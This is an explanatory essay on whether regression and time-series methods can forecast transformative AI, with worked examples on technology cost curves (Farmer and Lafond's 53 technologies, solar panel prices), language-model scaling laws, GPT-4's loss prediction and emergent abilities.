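# Forecasting Transformative AI from Past Data: Whether Regression and Time-Series Methods Carry Over to a New Technology

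## What a forecast from past data assumes

Regression and time-series analysis are statistical methods for predicting the future from patterns in past data. A regression is a formula that relates one measured quantity to others, or to time. A time-series method predicts later values of a quantity from its own earlier values. Firms use such methods to plan stock and production, and demographers to project population. Some researchers also use them to try to estimate when *transformative AI* might arrive, meaning AI that would affect society about as much as the industrial revolution did. No such AI has ever existed, and people who study forecasting disagree about whether past data can support any reliable forecast of its arrival. They disagree partly about AI and partly about what these methods need in order to work in any field.

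### A trend line and its margin of error

Take a quantity y that someone has measured once a year for six years:

| Year (t) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 10 | 16 | 50 | 70 | 190 | 280 |

On an ordinary graph the points curve upward. Their logarithms fall close to a straight line, because a logarithm turns multiplication into addition: in base 10, the logs of 10, 100 and 1,000 are 1, 2 and 3. So a forecaster would fit the formula

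log y = a + bt + error

Here a is the height of the line in year 0, b is its slope, and the error is the difference between the data point and the line in a given year. The usual method, least squares, picks the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared errors. For these six points it gives a = 0.99 and b = 0.303. Ten to the power 0.303 is about 2, so y roughly doubles every year. Extending the line to year 8 gives a log of 3.41, or a y of about 2,600. This last step is called extrapolation, which means extending a pattern beyond the range or period the data cover.

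More complex formulas seldom forecast better. Armstrong (2001), in *Extrapolation for Time-Series and Cross-Sectional Data*, reviewed 32 studies that compared simple methods with complex ones. The complex methods brought no improvement in 18 of them and made forecasts worse in nine. Adding an acceleration term, which lets the trend speed up or slow down, improved forecasts in one of eight studies and worsened them in five, although none of the eight examined a situation where acceleration would be expected to matter.

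The forecast of 2,600 needs a prediction interval, a range that should contain the future value with a stated probability. *Prediction intervals*, a section of Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's forecasting textbook, gives the standard method, in which the interval extends k standard deviations of the forecast error to either side of the central forecast, with k = 1.28 for an 80% interval and 1.96 for a 95% one. In the example, the forecast error for year 8 has a standard deviation of about 0.15 on the log scale, so the 95% interval runs from about 1,300 to 5,100. Because the example has only six data points, the usual correction for small samples widens the interval to 1,000–6,700.

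Both ranges depend on the formula being right. The multipliers assume that errors follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution, which is not always true. Goodwin and Wright, in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, cite the Black Monday stock-market crash, a fall of 20 standard deviations, which would be almost impossible under a normal distribution. The choice of model matters just as much. Castle and Hendry, in *Seeing into the Future*, forecast the logarithm of gross domestic product, the standard measure of economic output, from 1990 to 2030 with two models. One treated shocks as temporary departures from a fixed straight line, and the other let them accumulate. The central forecasts were nearly the same, but the intervals differed enormously in width. Almost all outcomes up to 2016 fell inside the narrower intervals, so wider intervals are not automatically better.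 Castle and Hendry point out that the formulas for intervals mostly assume that the model is the process that generated the data.

An out-of-sample test is a sounder way to learn how wrong a method tends to be. The forecaster fits the formula to data up to some date and scores its predictions against later data. In the example, a line through only the first four points gives about 157 for year 4, which is 18% below the actual value of 190, and about 314 for year 5, which is 12% above the actual value of 280. Armstrong describes a study of telephone sales in Michigan in which 95% intervals calculated from the fit to past data contained only 81% of the outcomes, while intervals built from the errors of earlier out-of-sample forecasts contained 95%.

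### What the method needs

The process behind the data has to be stable, but a stable process can still produce steady change. *What can be forecast?*, from the same textbook, says that forecasters usually assume the world will keep changing in the same way, not that it will stay the same. The doubling in the example fits this assumption. The forecast fails if there is a structural break, a change in the process after which the old pattern no longer holds. Suppose that after year 5 the quantity begins to double every two years instead of every year. By year 8 it is about 790, below the bottom of even the wider interval, and no one could have predicted the change from the six observations.

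Breaks also cause repeated forecast errors. Castle and Hendry show a series of forecasts of US output made around the Great Recession, each covering the next eight quarters. The forecasts repeatedly turn back up toward the old trend while actual output falls below them. Castle and Hendry call this graph a hedgehog because the forecast paths look like spines. Forecasters can switch to methods that adapt quickly once a break has appeared, but these methods give wider forecast intervals. Castle and Hendry say that no known method protects against a break that comes after the forecast is made.

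The measure has to stay the same too. Armstrong lists unnoticed changes of definition among the common sources of bad data, along with plain mistakes. The economist Robert Solow devoted half a page of a famous paper to a "structural shift" in his figures for the 1940s, which another economist later traced to arithmetic errors. Even an honest choice between measures can reverse a trend. When Armstrong wrote, the number of poor Americans was rising if poverty was measured by income but falling if it was measured by consumption.

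A forecast from past data needs enough observations. Armstrong says that extrapolating from fewer than five observations is risky, and that forecasts further ahead need more data. In one study of US population forecasts, accuracy improved as the record lengthened to ten years. Longer records hardly improved it further, except in fast-growing states.

Last, the past data must cover the conditions being forecast. Of four sources of data, Armstrong ranks historical records first for forecasting the effects of small changes but last for large ones, behind field experiments, laboratory experiments and data from analogous situations. In his running example, anyone who extended the trend in American gasoline prices in 1981 would have forecast a steep rise. But much of the past increase was general inflation, and the jump from 1979 to 1981 came from collusion among oil producers, which economists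 expect to break down. Armstrong removes the inflation, assumes the price returns gradually to its long-run path over six years, and gets a forecast that follows actual prices well up to 1997. He made it already knowing the outcome, though he can point to the economist Julian Simon, who was predicting falling resource prices in 1981. The correction depended on knowledge of the oil market that the price series alone would not have supplied.

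### Three ways of leaving the data

A forecast can go beyond its data to a later time, to values outside the observed range, or to a different kind of quantity. An electricity company forecasting next January's demand usually does only the first, because its records cover many past Januaries with similar weather and demand.

A series that keeps growing will exceed its observed range. The year-8 forecast in the example is nine times the largest value on record. If some limit lies between 280 and 2,600, it would not show up in the six data points, which all fall below it. Armstrong quotes Mark Twain's joke about this kind of extrapolation: the Lower Mississippi had shortened by 242 miles in 176 years, so in another 742 years it would be only a mile and three-quarters long.

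Forecasting a different quantity from the one measured also requires a rule for converting one into the other. A series of temperatures from a kettle can be extended to forecast later temperatures, but to forecast that the water will bubble, someone must also know that it bubbles at 212°F. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page in the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text. Perplexity has fallen along a steady line. According to the page, such lines often continue for another year or two, but nobody could have used this one to predict how well a model at a given perplexity would play chess.

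Henry Adams, the American historian, did all three at once. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how Adams began in 1904 with the rate at which coal extraction doubled, inferred a "Law of Acceleration" for technology in general, and then extended the law to human thought. He concluded that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Adams had real data on coal, but almost all of his error came from extending the trend to technology and then to thought, where he had no measurements to check the law against.

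### What "no precedent" means

The term "transformative AI" comes from the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he defined it by its consequences, roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or more significant than the agricultural or industrial revolution. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that older terms such as "human-level AI" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) direct attention to systems that resemble humans or are sufficiently general. An AI could in principle transform society without being either.

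The choice of target can move a forecast by decades. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in products, and when it begins to have large effects on society. They report a 2023 survey in which AI researchers put even odds on machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but on the full automation of labour only by 2116. So a trend that helps forecast what AI can do may be much less direct evidence of when AI will transform society.

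Transformative AI has by definition never arrived before, but some of the developments leading up to it have been measured. People often confuse the lack of precedent with a lack of such measurements, which were scarcer a few years ago. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda that drew on a survey of experts, found little published work attempting rigorous statistical models of AI progress, and said the data for anything like a climate model of AI did not exist. Six years later, Sarma and colleagues could cite a record going back to 2010 of the compute (the amount of computation) used to train leading models, which grew four- to sixfold a year, as well as records of investment and of scores on many tests.

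### The sceptical argument and the reply

The case against forecasting transformative AI with these methods runs as follows.

1. Regression and time-series methods are reliable only where past data cover cases like the one being forecast.
2. Past data contain no case like the arrival of transformative AI.
3. Therefore these methods cannot forecast its arrival reliably.

A forecast can be reliable without being precise. Goodwin and Wright illustrate this with the British lottery, where any given set of numbers has one chance in 13,983,816 of being drawn. Nobody can say which set will come up, but the probability is exactly right, and a person can use it to make sensible decisions. The sceptic objects that, for transformative AI, even a wide range of dates or a modest probability would have no basis.

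For the first premise, the sceptic can draw on general forecasting research, which is independent of the debate over AI. Besides Armstrong's ranking, there is Goodwin and Wright's point about reference classes, the sets of past cases that forecasters treat as similar enough to a new one to supply a base rate. A reference class samples only the past, so it goes out of date when the underlying system changes, and it usually lacks the rare, extreme events that matter most. Goodwin and Wright rate statistical forecasting "unreliable" when the reference class is sparse or inappropriate, but they also find fundamental weaknesses in expert judgment and prediction markets. On the second premise, Sarma and colleagues call AGI unprecedented and observe that no forecast of its arrival has ever come due, so nobody has a track record.

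Some who forecast transformative AI concede much of this. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Karnofsky admits to having no rich, clearly relevant data and no past forecasts of the same kind to learn from. There is no measure of AI's "transformativeness" that rises each year and could be projected forward. Karnofsky does not think this means transformative AI is far off, and the argument does not support that conclusion, because if the methods are unreliable, they are unreliable for late dates as well as early ones.

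Karnofsky replies that an event with no past record can still be forecast from trends in the things that lead to it. In January 2020, before there was any trend in overflowing hospitals or closed schools, some people predicted an emergency from the number of COVID-19 cases, which was still small but growing exponentially. Climate scientists likewise forecast temperatures and their consequences from greenhouse gas emissions, which gives a very different picture of 2100 from extending a line through past temperatures. For AI, the forecaster would extend the trends in its inputs and precursors, such as the size and cost of models, and then argue that past a certain point the odds of transformative AI become high.

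Such a forecast depends mostly on knowing the threshold at which the change happens. The boiling point of water is known because water has boiled before, and in an epidemic doctors have some idea how many cases will end up in hospital. A sceptic will say that AI has no such figure, and the page on perplexity states this outright. A defender can answer that a forecast in probabilities needs only some grounds for thinking one level likelier than another, not an exact threshold. Sarma and colleagues take a position between the two. They rate trends in compute and investment as highly robust signals and any specific date as a weak one, but they caution that "robust" describes how consistent and independent a signal is, not whether it predicts the date.

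How much the missing conversion matters depends on how far a forecast extends beyond its data, and the eight cases below are ordered by that distance. The prices of ordinary technologies come first because those forecasts concern the same quantity a few years later, and researchers can check old forecasts against what happened. Forecasts of AI test scores, task lengths and computing power extend progressively further, into untested ranges and then into quantities that nobody has measured. The last case is an event that has never happened, so the forecast depends largely on the choice of reference class.

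## The falling costs of 53 technologies

Gordon Moore, a former chief executive of Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" for the broader claim that a technology's cost falls by a steady percentage each year. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested how well this rule would have forecast the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, PVC and Japanese beer.

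### The data and the test

Most of the data come from a database that researchers at the Santa Fe Institute compiled from published studies. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, each with a yearly record of its inflation-adjusted cost per unit or, in a few cases, its price. The records run from 8 to 79 years, and more than half are for chemicals. Farmer and Lafond then dropped 13 technologies whose costs had not fallen at a statistically significant rate. Some examples:

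| Technology | Years of data | Average yearly change in cost | Noise (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −57% | 0.83 |
| Hard disk drives | 20 | −44% | 0.32 |
| Transistors | 38 | −39% | 0.24 |
| Solar panels | 34 | −10% | 0.15 |
| PVC | 23 | −7% | 0.06 |
| Milk (US) | 79 | −2% | 0.02 |
| Crude oil (dropped) | 23 | +1% | 0.07 |
| Nuclear electricity (dropped) | 20 | +14% | 0.22 |

K is the standard deviation of the yearly changes in the natural logarithm of cost. A K of 0.15 means that a typical year's change differs from the average by roughly 15 percentage points.

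Farmer and Lafond ran a hindcast, an out-of-sample test on past data. They took six consecutive years of a technology's costs, which contain five yearly changes, and forecast every later year in the record up to 20 years ahead. Then they moved the window forward by one year and repeated the process, which produced 6,391 forecasts across all 53 technologies. They chose such a short window because it left more years to forecast, although longer windows gave smaller errors.

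### Moore's law as a random walk

The usual way to fit Moore's law is the regression on time from the previous section, here with y as the natural log of cost, μ as its average yearly change and e as the error:

yₜ = y₀ + μt + eₜ

Farmer and Lafond used a random walk with drift instead:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

This year's log cost is last year's, plus the drift μ, plus a random shock n.

The two formulas treat shocks differently. Suppose a silicon shortage pushes the cost of solar panels 20% above the trend one year. In the regression, the shock affects only that year, so the forecast for the next year returns to the trend line. In the random walk, next year's cost starts from this year's, so the extra 20% stays until other shocks happen to cancel it, and after ten years its log cost contains the sum of ten shocks. Castle and Hendry's two forecasts of economic output differed in the same way.

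Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, had used regressions on a similar set of technologies. Their forecast for solar electricity begins with a sharp drop in the first year because recent costs were above the trend line. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate than regression on average, especially over short periods.

### How large the errors should be

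To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond estimate the drift as the average of the last m yearly changes, multiply it by τ and add the result to the latest log cost. The forecast has two sources of error, which give the two terms of the error formula.

1. New shocks arrive. Each has variance K², and τ independent shocks have a total variance of τK².
2. The estimated drift is wrong. An average of m changes has variance K²/m. The forecast multiplies the drift by τ, which multiplies the variance by τ², giving τ²K²/m.

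The past shocks that distort the estimate are independent of the future ones, so the variances add:

variance of the forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

For a technology with K = 0.15 and a record of 20 yearly changes, the error of a ten-year forecast has a variance of 0.0225 × (10 + 100/20), or about 0.34, and a standard deviation of 0.58. Since the error is measured in natural logs, an error of one standard deviation means the actual cost is about 1.8 times the forecast, or the forecast divided by 1.8.

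In this example, two thirds of the variance comes from new shocks. The second term exceeds the first once τ is larger than m, so when a forecast extends a trend for longer than the record behind it, most of the variance comes from uncertainty about the slope. In a 20-year forecast from five yearly changes, that share is 80%.

K also affects the forecast error, and it tends to be larger for technologies that improve faster. Farmer and Lafond fitted a line to this relationship. It gives a K of about 0.40 for a technology with a drift of −0.5, which is close to the drift for transistors. With that K, the ten-year error in the example would be a factor of 4.7 instead of 1.8.

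### How large the errors were

The formula lets us pool errors from very different technologies. A forecast of DNA sequencing costs 15 years out will usually miss by far more than a forecast of milk costs next year. But if the model is right, dividing each error by its expected size should make them all follow the same Student t distribution, which has fatter tails than a normal one because the forecaster also has to estimate K. To allow for chance, Farmer and Lafond simulated thousands of data sets from the model, ran the same hindcasts on them and compared the results with the real ones.

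The errors grew with the horizon at about the rate the formula predicts. But the squared errors were about twice as large as they should have been. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to autocorrelation, a tendency for a year of unusually fast or slow progress to be followed by another. One possible cause is that many of the records are averages over a year, which can create autocorrelation by themselves. They allowed for it by carrying part of each shock over into the next year's change:

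yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = μ + vₜ + θvₜ₋₁

With θ = 0.63, the predicted errors match the actual ones well at nearly every horizon from 1 to 20 years, and the pooled errors are statistically compatible with the predicted distribution. In the worked example, the ten-year error rises from a factor of 1.8 to about 2.2.

This is a good fit, but Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it made the errors match. When they estimated θ from the individual cost records, the average was only about 0.25, and the tests rejected that value. So θ may reflect something else that makes forecasts worse, such as structural breaks. They say the records are too short to show whether the model is correctly specified. Still, a single value of θ fit all 20 horizons, which it could easily have failed to do.

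Forecast errors shrank as the window of past data grew from four yearly changes to 16, about as much as they would have if each technology's drift had never changed, so a cost from 15 years earlier was still informative. There is some evidence that forecasts more than about 11 years ahead were biased towards slightly faster progress than occurred, although few of the records are long enough to test this.

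### Counting production instead of years

Under Moore's law, progress depends only on the date. Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft manufacturing in 1936, proposed that cost depends on how many units an industry has made so far, and falls by a constant percentage each time that total doubles. A common explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing.

Nagy and colleagues compared Wright's law, Moore's law and four other formulas on 62 technologies. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula combining the two fitted past costs well but forecast so badly that they left it out of the final comparison. This result agrees with Armstrong's finding that added complexity seldom helps.

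The two laws perform so similarly because production in most of these industries grew by a fairly steady percentage each year, so cumulative production also grew steadily and closely tracked the passage of time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates that the log of cumulative solar production rose by 0.318 a year while the log of the price fell by 0.121. Dividing the second rate by the first predicts a Wright exponent of −0.38, which matches the paper's direct estimate. The price therefore fell by about 23% with each doubling of cumulative production. In the paper's hindcasts on 51 technologies, Wright's law beat Moore's law only slightly, even though it was given the true figures for later production, which a real forecaster would not have.

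The choice matters more when production departs from its trend. If Wright's law describes a cause, a government can make a technology cheaper by buying more of it, and Way et al. (2022) estimated that moving rapidly to green energy would probably save trillions of dollars compared with staying on fossil fuels. But Lafond and colleagues stress that the data show only a correlation. Lower prices also lead people to buy more, which would produce the same pattern.

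### Solar panels since 2013

Farmer and Lafond also forecast the future price of solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. They expected the price to keep falling by about 10% a year, with a 5% chance that it would be higher in 2030 than in 2013. Their formula and parameters give a median of about $0.25 for 2025 in 2013 dollars, with a 95% interval from $0.05 to $1.23.

According to the industry roadmap ITRPV (2026), the average panel price at the end of 2025 was 9 cents. US consumer prices rose by nearly 40% over the period, so that is about 6.5 cents in 2013 dollars, roughly a quarter of the median forecast. The price had fallen by about 19% a year. It was inside the 95% interval, but under the model there was only about a one-in-20 chance of a price that low. A year earlier, panels were slightly cheaper, and the price was almost exactly at the interval's lower limit.

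The forecast was right that panels would get much cheaper, but it badly underestimated how much. The interval contained the outcome partly because it was so wide, with a top about 25 times its bottom. Wright's law would also have underestimated the fall. Each year, ITRPV uses all the data since 1976 to recalculate how much the price falls with each doubling of shipments. Its estimate has risen from 24.9% to 26% over the last two editions, as recent prices have fallen below the old curve.

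Some of the forecast error may come from the measurements. No single source covers the whole period consistently, so Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) joins three sources to cover 1975 to 2024. Prices may also have fallen below costs. By the end of 2025, factories could make about twice as many panels as the industry shipped that year, and PV Tech reports that low prices had made production unprofitable for many leading Chinese manufacturers. But even if the true cost were 50% above the price, it would be well under half the median forecast.

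The fast decline in the cost of solar electricity may now be ending. In *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency, Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026) find that the cost has begun to stabilise and expect it to fall more slowly up to 2035.

The forecast depends heavily on each technology's own record. The price of coal has stayed within a factor of about three for 150 years, with no long-term trend, so the same method would forecast no change. The cost of nuclear electricity in the United States rose by a factor of two or three over the period that Farmer and Lafond plot, so the method would forecast a further rise.

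### Formulas against experts

The main alternative is to ask experts. For several decades, expert forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) write in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that experts' technology forecasts are often inaccurate and seriously overconfident, with actual values too often falling outside the stated ranges.

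*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares experts' past forecasts for six energy technologies with forecasts generated from the same period using versions of Moore's and Wright's laws, and checks both against costs in 2019. The formulas' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did. CMCC, a climate research centre involved in the work, reports in its summary, *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, that the formulas' median forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies.

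The sample is small, and the forecasts covered no more than ten years. The six technologies also belong to one sector, so they are not six independent tests. Meng and colleagues found that both experts and formulas underestimated progress for almost every technology, probably because policy and market forces had changed the whole energy sector. Farmer and Lafond's intervals describe one technology at a time, so someone who applied them to a portfolio of energy technologies and assumed that the errors were independent would have been far too confident about the total.

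The formulas also need data. CMCC notes that for emerging technologies experts are often the only source available.

### From old technologies to a new one

The sceptic's first premise was that these methods are reliable only where past data cover cases like the new one. Farmer and Lafond's results count against a strict reading of it. All 53 technologies were once new, and six years of cost data were enough to forecast each one with errors of a predictable size, without any knowledge of how the technology worked. Some of the records contain clear structural breaks, which Farmer and Lafond did not model. These breaks contribute to the measured errors, so intervals based on those errors partly allow for them. No method protects against a break after the forecast, as Castle and Hendry rightly say, but a forecaster can learn from other technologies how much breaks usually add to forecast errors.

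This helps only with breaks of the usual size, and only for a technology that already has a cost record. Farmer and Lafond used pooling to estimate how quickly errors grow, but they still took the slope of each forecast from the technology's own past. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and solar cells had their first practical use on a satellite in 1958. By 2013 the price of solar panels had fallen by a factor of about 2,330, while nuclear power had become more expensive. Nobody in 1958 could have predicted this difference from the pooled errors of other technologies.

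Data from similar technologies can partly substitute for a cost record. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues (2024), who ask experts how complex a technology's design is and how much customisation it needs, then look up how fast costs fell for similar technologies. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with 83–100% of the actual costs. All three are energy technologies that companies went on to build in quantity, so the method was tested on fairly similar technologies. The forecaster also has to decide which experience to count. *The structure of technological learning*, on equipment for making hydrogen, finds that equally defensible models can give very different projections from the same assumed learning rate, depending for instance on whether experience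 in one region lowers costs in another.

There is no past data on transformative AI from which to estimate a slope, but there is for some of its inputs, such as training compute. Forecasts based on compute resemble Wright's law more than Moore's, because they predict progress from accumulated effort rather than from the date.

The sample is also skewed toward technologies that succeeded. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of unbroken cost and production data, which a technology that failed early would not have. Lafond and colleagues warn of a strong sample bias because their data come from published studies of cost declines. Many inventions fail, and *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* finds that even the technologies MIT's *Technology Review* picked as breakthroughs had a poor record.

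Farmer and Lafond added to the problem by dropping the 13 technologies whose costs showed no significant decline. They chose these by looking at each complete record, including the years their forecasts were supposed to predict, which a forecaster partway through the record could not have done. This filter tends to remove technologies whose costs fell for a while and then rose, and a trend forecast would have done badly on those. They checked that their results hold when a random half of the technologies is left out, but only among the 53 that had passed the filter. The study is therefore much better evidence about how steadily costs fall in technologies that succeed than about whether a new technology will succeed.

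Almost all of this evidence concerns cost, which is its largest gap. Farmer and Lafond chose cost because it is available and comparable across technologies, but they still had trouble keeping the unit constant, since a modern television is a very different product from an early one. Only two series in Lafond and colleagues' data, milk and cars, measure performance instead.

There is less later work on other measures, and its results are less encouraging. *Technological knowledge progress* applied the same family of laws to technological knowledge in 66 developing and emerging economies and got mixed results. Some of the laws implied that knowledge would double in about five years, while others implied that learning would delay the doubling by many years. Lafond's review of this research, *Forecasting Technological Progress*, cites a 2020 study by Triulzi, Alstott and Magee that estimates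 rates of performance improvement from patents. Those estimates could help a forecaster choose a slope, but making them is different from testing forecasts with thousands of hindcasts.

A cost trend shows how cheap an existing function is becoming, but it may be little help in predicting when a technology will be able to do something new. Farmer and Lafond forecast the price of solar panels. Solar power also needed storage to supply electricity through the night, and their forecast left out the cost of storage. Dardour and colleagues report that the best sites with batteries now deliver power around the clock for less than $85 per megawatt-hour, after battery costs fell by about 95% since 2010. Even an accurate forecast of panel prices would not have predicted when this would happen.

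## Predicting how larger language models will score

Like Wright's law, the scaling laws for language models are regressions on inputs instead of time. They use a model's size and the amount of text it is trained on to predict its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. One of them held up over a ten-thousandfold increase in compute. But predicting whether a model will write working programs also requires converting the loss into a measure of that ability, and this conversion has been much less reliable.

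### The formula

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. Researchers average this loss over a large body of text that the model was not trained on. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and at 10% the loss would be 2.30.

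Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The training texts ran from 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the final loss with this formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited data. The regression estimates E, A, B, α and β.

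Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With these values we can predict the loss of Chinchilla, a model that Hoffmann's team built with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.3478 + 2085.43/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.3658 = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.974

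Chinchilla used about as much compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but divided it differently:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6ND operations, so with a fixed budget, a larger model must be trained on less text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best split by writing D in terms of N and the budget and setting the derivative of the loss to zero. The loss is lowest when α times the size term equals β times the data term. For Chinchilla, both products are about 0.028. For Gopher, they are 0.018 and 0.048, so Gopher was too large for the amount of text it was trained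 on. Because α and β are nearly equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays around 20 as budgets grow.

Gopher's design was in line with a 2020 scaling law that recommended very large models trained on relatively little text. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers who derived that law had extrapolated from the early stages of training, which biased them toward large models trained for too few steps. Chinchilla, which tested the new law, had over four times as many parameters as the largest model used to fit it, and it clearly beat Gopher. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than seven points higher than Gopher.

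### Two fits to the same experiments

The values that Hoffmann's team first published were wrong. Their fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the lead authors later confirmed, and rounding made matters worse. Even without the rounding, the faulty fit and the corrected one drift apart outside the data:

| Parameters and tokens | Loss, original fit | Loss, corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, 20 billion | 2.531 | 2.530 |
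| 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| 1 trillion, 20 trillion | 1.795 | 1.878 |

The two fits are practically the same within the range of the experiments, but at Chinchilla's size they differ by 0.053, twice the predicted difference between Chinchilla and Gopher. The original fit also implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann's team used 20 for Chinchilla because two other methods in the same paper supported that ratio.

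The stated uncertainty did not reflect this. The original paper put the exponent that governs the best model size between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that an interval this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, and the team had probably done fewer than 500.

The constants also depend on the text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to another collection of web pages and got the equivalent of a floor of 1.87. So a scaling law is a good guide to a larger model of the same kind on the same sort of data, but a forecaster has to estimate it again when the kind of model or data changes.

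### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI tried this on a much longer extrapolation, described in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It trained a series of small models with the same methods as GPT-4, each using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It then fitted a simpler formula to their losses, L = aC^b + c, in which C is compute, b is negative and c is the floor. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run. GPT-4's final loss, measured on OpenAI's internal code, matched the prediction almost exactly.

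This forecast is about the best result that extrapolation has had in AI. But it came from one company that controlled the architecture, the data and the training method, and kept GPT-4's compute secret, so an outsider in 2022 could not have made it.

OpenAI also tried to predict an ability: how often GPT-4 would write correct solutions to HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. A small model may solve a given problem once in a thousand attempts. Its score then looks like zero, but with enough attempts researchers can measure the pass rate. OpenAI found that the average of minus the logarithm of the pass rate fell as a power of compute:

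−average(log pass rate) = αC^(−k)

Here α and k are new constants, unrelated to those in the earlier formula. OpenAI fitted them to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training.

The method can't handle a problem that a small model never solves, since the logarithm of zero is undefined. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction was very accurate for the group it chose to plot. OpenAI reported that predictions for four of the other five groups were almost as accurate, and that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. A forecast would have been most useful for the 15 excluded problems, because they required something the small models could not do at all.

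The report also describes a task, "hindsight neglect", on which extrapolation would have predicted a change in the wrong direction. The model judges whether a bet was sensible in cases where a good bet happened to lose or a bad one happened to win. Larger models had been doing worse on this task, but GPT-4 got nearly everything right.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. It calls them emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a set of arithmetic problems, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, and then the score jumped at 13 billion parameters, even though the models' loss had been improving smoothly.

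Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jump usually comes from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. In this invented example the loss halves with every tenfold increase in compute:

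| Compute | Loss per token | Chance of getting one token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 67% | 2% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 82% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 61% |

On a test of 50 such questions, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero, and the next would probably get one right or none. A forecaster would have no trend to extend from those scores alone, but could have predicted the whole last column from the loss.

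As evidence, Schaeffer's team found that over 92% of the apparently emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, showed up under one of two scoring rules, either an exact match with the right answer or all-or-nothing marking of multiple-choice questions. When the team rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, the improvement became gradual. They could also produce "emergent" abilities in image-recognition networks by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

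I think this shows that nothing discontinuous has to be happening inside the model. But it helps a forecaster less than it seems to. People who use a model care about the whole answer, so the steep column is often the one to predict, and that requires a formula that converts token probabilities into scores. In the example, the formula is p¹⁰ by construction. Somebody has to find the formula for a real task such as writing a program, which may be correct in many different ways and where one early mistake may ruin everything after it.

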